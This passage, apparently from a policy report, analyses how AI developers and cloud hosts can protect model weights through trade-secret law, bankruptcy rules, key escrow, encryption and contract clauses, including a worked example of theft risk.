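If a developer proves misappropriation, a US court can order the host to stop and to take steps to protect the secret. It can award damages for the developer's loss and for any further gain by the host. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, so a host that caused a $1 billion loss could owe $3 billion. EU courts can order a company to destroy or hand over files that contain the secret.

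These orders are useful when the host has a file in a known place, but much less useful when its engineers have learned something. Under the US statute, an injunction can't prevent a person from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse, not just on what the person knows. An employee's personal skills are not trade secrets under the Ninth Circuit's guidance.

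Suppose a Microsoft engineer spends a year adapting Kestrel, the OpenAI model from the earlier example, and in that time learns its secret data-ordering method and becomes good at spotting training runs that will fail. The method may be a trade secret, and a court could forbid Microsoft to use it outside its licence. The ability to spot failing runs is probably a personal skill. The court can't make the engineer forget either one, and OpenAI would have to prove that Microsoft's next model used the method.

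Microsoft would hold most of the evidence of misuse. US courts can make a defendant disclose training records, source code and even weights, but the developer first needs enough grounds for suspicion to sue. It has three years to do so from when it discovered the misuse, or should have discovered it with reasonable care.

If the host has already used Heron's weights to train a new model, deleting the weights also doesn't remove what that model gained from them. The EU directive lets courts take "infringing goods" off the market, including goods whose design benefits significantly from a misused secret, but it is unclear whether a model that customers use over the internet counts as goods. In exceptional circumstances, a US court can let the host keep using the secret in return for a royalty.

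Encryption that works spares the developer all of this, because the host never has the weights to misuse. Encryption matters even more if the host might leak the weights because, according to the directive's preamble, once a secret has become public, its holder can't return to the earlier position.

### If the developer goes bankrupt

A host that sells products built on a developer's model also has to plan for the developer going bankrupt. In a US bankruptcy, the trustee, or the company itself acting in that role, can reject a contract that both sides still have to perform, which counts as a breach. In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled in *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* that a licensee whose contract was rejected also lost its right to use the technology. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code.

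Cooley's *Section 365(n) of the United States Bankruptcy Code* (2008), a law firm's copy of the text, lets the licensee, after rejection, either treat the contract as over or keep its rights, as they were just before the bankruptcy, for the rest of the contract's term. If it keeps them, it must go on paying royalties and can't deduct what the developer owes it under the contract.

The licensee can also ask in writing for the intellectual property, including any "embodiment" of it, and the trustee must hand it over, but only "to the extent provided in such contract" or in a supplementary agreement. The trustee must not interfere with the licensee's contractual rights, including any right to get the material from someone else.

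The Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets (Cooley, *Section 101(35A) of the United States Bankruptcy Code*, 2010), so weights should qualify even without copyright. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill that introduced this definition, *Intellectual Property Bankruptcy Protection Act* (1988), also listed confidential research information, partly because some states defined trade secrets narrowly. The final law omitted that category, so a host may be unable to claim research methods that fall short of a trade secret.

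Section 365(n) is much older than large AI models, and how it applies to encrypted weights has to be inferred because there is no settled case law. Suppose the host has Heron's weights as an encrypted file, the developer holds the only key, and the trustee rejects the contract and shuts down the key service. If the host chooses to keep its rights, it still has permission to serve Heron but can't get the key.

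If the developer promised to deliver usable weights, the host can demand a readable copy or the key. If the contract granted only the right to serve, the host has a weaker case, because it can't force the trustee to keep performing the contract, and running a key service is performance. The host might argue that the key is part of an embodiment. The committee gave source code and genetic material as examples, and the Commerce Department, in a letter printed with the report, wanted the term to cover materials a licensee can't do without. But both assumed that the contract had promised access to the material.

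The host could also argue that the shutdown was interference. The trustee would answer that it had only stopped providing a service, and the statute's wording seems to favour that answer. But a judge might hesitate to let a valuable licence become useless because the host lacks a key that costs nothing to copy.

| Terms before the bankruptcy | What the host can probably demand after rejection |
|---|---|
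| The developer runs the model and the host only sells access | Nothing under section 365(n), unless the contract also licenses intellectual property |
| Right to serve, with the developer holding the only key | Continued permission, but probably not the key |
| Licence with a duty to deliver usable weights | Continued permission, and readable weights or the key |
| Licence with a copy of the key held by a third party | Continued permission, and the key from the third party on the agreed terms |

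If the host makes a written request before the trustee rejects the contract, the trustee must either perform it or provide the intellectual property, again to the extent the contract provides. This could keep a key service running for the first weeks, though the host might need a court order if the trustee refused.

The host can claim only material that existed on the day of the bankruptcy filing. If OpenAI went bankrupt, Microsoft could therefore probably keep its licence to existing models through 2032, but it couldn't make the trustee develop new ones. Microsoft might owe no royalties, since an April 2026 amendment ended its revenue-share payments to OpenAI. Section 365(n) also preserves exclusivity, but Microsoft gave that up in the same amendment, so the trustee could license the models to Microsoft's competitors.

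### Leaving a key with a third party

The usual protection against a supplier's collapse is escrow. The developer deposits the material with an independent agent, who releases it to the host if specified events occur. In 1988 the Senate committee described such an arrangement for cases where a licensor becomes unable or unwilling to supply its licensee. Section 365(n) preserves the host's rights under the escrow agreement even if the trustee rejects the main licence.

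Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Drafting to Protect Your IP Rights in Licensors Bankruptcy* (2015) recommends a clause that gives the licensee a copy of the licensed material if the licensor's obligations end in bankruptcy. Its sample wording also states that the licence covers "intellectual property" under the Bankruptcy Code. That statement can't create a trade secret where none exists, because the Code's definition depends on other law.

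With an AI model, the agent can hold either the weights or the key that decrypts them. Depositing the weights creates another copy that thieves could steal, and the developer has to make a new deposit with every release. A key is easier to store, and a thief who steals it still needs the encrypted weights. Either way, the host will also need the inference code.

If the agent released the key to the host, the host would have a readable copy of the weights, even if it had paid only for the right to serve the model. The agent could instead run a standby key service that sends the key only to approved enclaves, so the host could keep selling Heron's answers without being able to read the weights. But someone would have to approve new versions of the program after the developer had gone, or the host couldn't fix bugs or move to new hardware.

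The companies also have to agree on when the agent acts. Bankruptcy alone is a poor trigger, because a bankrupt developer may keep its key service running for months. A rule that the agent steps in after 48 hours without keys would suit the host better. But a developer might withhold keys deliberately, for example because it has found that a model is dangerous, and the agent would override that decision two days later. A safety exception would prevent this, but the agreement would have to say who decides whether the danger is real.

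## What hiding the weights changes under each kind of right

Escrow and key services take effort to negotiate, so a developer will bother with them only if it gains something by hiding the weights. A host's existing contractual right to the model may remove that benefit, but this is much more plausible for some of the known partnerships than for others.

| Host and developer | Serve the model | Hold a copy | Build on the model | Learn the methods | Until when | Duty to deliver weights |
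|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 terms | Yes | Very likely | Yes, up to a size limit | Yes | Models through 2032; methods through 2030 or until verified AGI | Undisclosed, but probable |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, April 2026 terms | Yes | Very likely | Probably; size limit unclear | Transfers ending, with an exception | Models through 2032 | Undisclosed, but probable |
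| Amazon and Anthropic | Yes | No known right, but Bedrock may give it a copy | Customers can fine-tune; Amazon's own right undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Google and Anthropic | Yes | No known right | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Sells access; Anthropic runs the model | No known right | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
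| Amazon and OpenAI | Yes | No known right | Can "tailor" customised models | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Google and OpenAI | Yes | No known right | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

"Undisclosed" means that no published contract, filing or announcement answers the question, so the host may still have the right. The entries for Microsoft and OpenAI come from the companies' announcements, except for the end of research transfers, which OpenAI described to the Financial Times. The entries on other rights to serve come from company announcements, Anthropic's filing and the CMA's decisions.

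No company has publicly denied having a duty to deliver weights. The CMA found "disclosure obligations" in OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft, but it redacted what OpenAI had to disclose. In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. OpenAI was trying to reassure people about its security before an AI safety summit, so it had no reason to invent an exception for Microsoft. Microsoft was therefore probably still receiving weights three years after GPT-3, perhaps including those of unreleased models. The statement doesn't show whether the contract required this or whether Microsoft could read the files.

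Press reports disagree about how the October 2025 agreement changed these rights. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft had rights to the weights of OpenAI's production models until 2032 but would not get the weights of research models. Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025) instead says that Microsoft's rights to weights could end when an expert panel confirmed AGI. The companies' summary contradicts this, because it excludes weights from research IP, and only the rights to research IP had that end date.

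Fortune's account is harder to dismiss. The summary counts internal models as research IP, which Microsoft had rights to, but its wording is muddled enough that Fortune could be right about their weights. If so, OpenAI could have hidden an internal model's weights from Microsoft without breaching the contract. Fortune also reported that OpenAI still had to share many of its research techniques, which would be a duty to deliver methods.

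Amazon's right to build on Claude is similarly unclear. In late 2024 Amazon announced that AWS customers could fine-tune new Claude models on their own data for a period before anyone else could. But the announcement doesn't mention any right for Amazon itself to build models on Claude.

### The argument that hiding is pointless

The case against hiding the weights from a host with rights to them is short:

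1. The host has a right to the weights.
2. Encryption stops only those who lack the weights.
3. Encrypting the weights therefore achieves nothing against the host.

This is plainly correct for some models. According to Microsoft, the October 2025 agreement let OpenAI publish the weights of models that met certain capability criteria, and hiding weights from a partner is pointless once anyone can download them. The argument is much weaker for models whose weights the developer keeps secret.

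The argument confuses having a right to the weights with having the weights. If OpenAI sent Microsoft only an encrypted file, Microsoft could not read the weights until OpenAI relented or a court intervened, however strong its right to them. The argument works only if the host already has a readable copy or can easily get one.

Most hosts in the table also have no known right to the weights, so the argument does not apply to them.

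Microsoft holds its right to OpenAI's weights as a company and decides which employees may use them. Suppose 12 engineers at a host need readable weights to adapt a model, while 2,000 other employees maintain the servers that run it. Encryption on those servers can hide the weights from the maintenance staff without hindering the engineers. An outsider who breaks into the host's network has no right to the weights.

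Rights also expire, so a host that is allowed to use the weights in 2032 may have no right to them in 2033. And encryption can limit how a host uses the weights even while it has a right to them. If the developer releases the key only to a program that answers customers, the host can use the weights only to answer customers.

### How a host could get around the encryption

Defenders of the argument can reply that a host has other ways to get the weights. It may keep a second, unprotected copy, demand the keys under its contract, or use its bargaining power to change the contract.

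How seriously to take this depends partly on what kind of attacker a host would be. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five levels of attacker and five levels of security. According to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, the attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and the researchers estimated how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack would be for these attackers. A cloud company is hard to place on this scale because it already controls the building and machines that other attackers would have to break into.

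The white paper on confidential inference by Anthropic and Pattern Labs treats the host as a possible attacker, but it also has a section on what the host must guarantee to the other parties. So even a design meant to keep the host out needs some cooperation from it.

A second copy of the weights is the most practical way around the encryption. The host might keep one for fine-tuning, for testing or as insurance against the developer's collapse. According to Fierce Network, RAND identified five environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public APIs and customers' own premises. It also warned that strong security against one category of attack does not protect against the others. The host's copy adds another place to protect, and the developer may have no control over security there.

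If the contract obliges the developer to deliver usable weights, the developer must hand over the decryption keys when the host demands them. Encryption still has some value, because the developer learns which model the host wants and when, and can ask for access limits before handing over the keys.

A host that lacks such a right can press for one the next time the developer needs something. Anthropic expects to pay another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, according to the Hindustan Times. Google could ask for broader rights to Claude in those negotiations. OpenAI's newer hosts could ask for rights comparable to Microsoft's, which the April 2026 amendment lets OpenAI grant to other clouds, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal*.

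Encryption can't remove this pressure, but it forces the host to ask for access. Without encryption, the host's engineers might gradually start using the weights for new purposes without anyone at the developer agreeing. If they need a key, the developer's managers have to decide whether to provide one, and can ask for something in return.

### How much a second copy matters

Suppose a developer's weights are on a host's servers, with a 5 percent chance each year that someone steals them, and encryption cuts this to 1 percent. Suppose the host also keeps a readable copy for its engineers, with a separate 5 percent chance of theft, and that the two thefts are independent. These numbers are invented for illustration.

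Without encryption, the chance that neither copy is stolen during the year is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent, so the risk of at least one theft is 9.75 percent. With encryption on the servers, the chance that neither is stolen is 0.99 × 0.95, or 94.05 percent, so the risk falls to 5.95 percent.

| | No other copy | A second copy at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk without encryption | 5 percent | 9.75 percent |
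| Yearly risk with encryption on the servers | 1 percent | 5.95 percent |
| Reduction in percentage points | 4 | 3.8 |

Encryption prevents almost as many thefts with a second copy as without one, so it is still useful. But the second copy accounts for most of the remaining risk. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 26 percent with the second copy and 5 percent without it. If the developer could protect the second copy equally well, the yearly risk would fall from 5.95 to 1.99 percent.

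The thefts may not be independent, because one stolen administrator's account might give access to both the servers and the second copy. In the extreme case, everyone able to steal the weights from the servers could also steal the second copy. The total risk would then be 5 percent with or without encryption on the servers, so hiding the weights there would be pointless.

Encryption therefore helps more when more potential thieves can reach the servers but not the second copy. There could be many such thieves, since a popular model runs in many data centres and the host can keep its second copy in just one. A contract can put that copy out of more thieves' reach by restricting it to one building and a few named people. If this cut the copy's risk of theft from 5 to 0.5 percent, the total risk with encrypted servers would be about 1.5 percent, again assuming the risks are independent.

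### Use beyond the licence

Suppose a host has the right only to serve Heron, but its engineers want to use Heron's weights as the starting point for a competing model. If the developer releases keys only to the serving program, the engineers have to break the enclave first. The contract also forbids the project, but the developer has to find out about it before it can enforce the contract.

Encryption is harder to match to a licence that allows only some kinds of model development. The October 2025 agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's IP to make its own models, up to a limit on computing power. An enclave that runs only a serving program would block this permitted work along with the work the licence forbids. OpenAI could instead approve a training program that runs inside an enclave and records how much computing it uses.

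To make the encryption allow the same uses as the contract, the companies could attach a list of approved programs to the licence and have the key service release keys only to those programs. The host would also want a deadline for the developer to approve new programs, because the developer could otherwise block permitted work by delaying. The contract would need a separate ban on training with the model's answers, because encryption can't prevent that.

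### A disloyal employee

The host and the developer both want to stop employees from stealing the weights, so this should be the easiest issue for them to agree on. Encryption reduces the number of employees who could steal them. A contract is unlikely to deter a thief who is willing to break the law, but it can give the host a financial reason to supervise its staff.

The developer may find it hard to recover its losses from anyone else. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), the judge ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate them. That case involved a developer's engineer rather than a host's, but a developer might have similar trouble proving that a host, or a company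 that ended up with the weights, was behind an employee's theft.

A hosting contract can avoid that problem by making the host pay for thefts by its staff, even if the host didn't encourage them. The contract should also restrict access to readable weights to named people, on a list the developer can inspect. The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's security policy was hard to resolve partly because outsiders didn't know how many people at the hosts had access.

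A dedicated site could help keep the list short. Amazon's Rainier campus is dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon could presumably keep staff who work only for other customers out of such a site, which is harder in a shared data centre.

### A safety pause that the host ignores

Suppose the developer discovers that Heron can help ordinary users break into banks. It withdraws Heron from its own API and asks the host to stop offering it too. The host refuses because its customers depend on Heron and it finds the evidence unconvincing.

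If the developer controls the keys, it can stop releasing them. But servers that are already running have the weights in memory and can keep answering questions until they restart, which could be weeks later. To make a pause work quickly, the developer has to design the approved program in advance to shut down unless it regularly gets a new approval, for example every hour.

The host may then sue for breach of contract, because the developer promised to keep Heron available. It may also suspect that the developer is using safety as an excuse to move customers to its own service. If the host has a readable copy, as Microsoft may have of GPT-6.1 Astra, it can keep offering the model despite the pause until a court orders it to stop.

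A suspension clause could let the developer withhold keys for up to 14 days, as long as it also withdraws the model from its own service and every other host. The developer would then lose sales too, which should discourage false alarms. An independent expert would have to approve a longer pause. The clause should also require the host to stop using any readable copy during the pause. The "appropriate safety guardrails" in the October 2025 agreement may have included something like this for models made after AGI.

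### A government order to the host

A government might order a host to hand over a model stored in its data centre. If the host has only an encrypted file and no key, it can comply without revealing the weights. A contract can't override a valid order, though it can require the host to contest the order and warn the developer where the law allows.

Encryption helps most when a government has power over the host but not the developer, as in a foreign country where the host has a data centre and the developer has no staff. It helps much less against the US government, which can directly order OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over the weights. A government might also try to make the host help it break the enclave, and the host could be very useful because it controls the hardware.

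The contract should therefore list the countries where the host may keep the weights and let the developer immediately stop releasing keys to any of them. These limits also need to cover the host's readable copies, or officials could ask for one of those. If the companies put a key in escrow, they also have to consider which governments could give orders to the escrow agent.

If the government instead orders the host to stop serving the model, encryption makes no difference, because the host can switch off its own machines. The contract then only has to specify who bears the lost revenue. A clause that excuses the host for obeying a valid order would prevent the developer from treating the shutdown as a breach.

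### The end of the licence

After the licence ends, a developer that controls the keys can withhold them. If the host has a readable copy, the developer has to rely on the host's promise to delete it, and one forgotten backup could keep the model available.

An abrupt end is difficult because customers depend on the model. A hospital that uses it in its records system may need months to replace it, and the host won't want to cut the hospital off without notice. The companies could agree on a period of perhaps six months in which the host can serve existing customers but not accept new ones, and program the key service to follow the same dates. The contract should also require the host to delete its readable copies and let an outside auditor confirm the deletion.

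Adapted models need a clause too. If Microsoft has trained Kestrel further for use in Excel, the resulting weights come from both companies' work. Microsoft might argue that it can keep its version after 2032, and OpenAI might reply that the version is still Kestrel. The companies would also have to settle whether any licence to older models continues after 2032, as the Financial Times reported, before setting an end date for a key service.

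Methods that the host learned during the licence are much harder to take back. In a later study, RAND says that research insights are far harder to contain than weights, because weights can be centralised and secured, whereas insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. But weights are easier to contain only while the developer keeps them in a few places, and each readable copy it delivers to a host makes them harder to contain.
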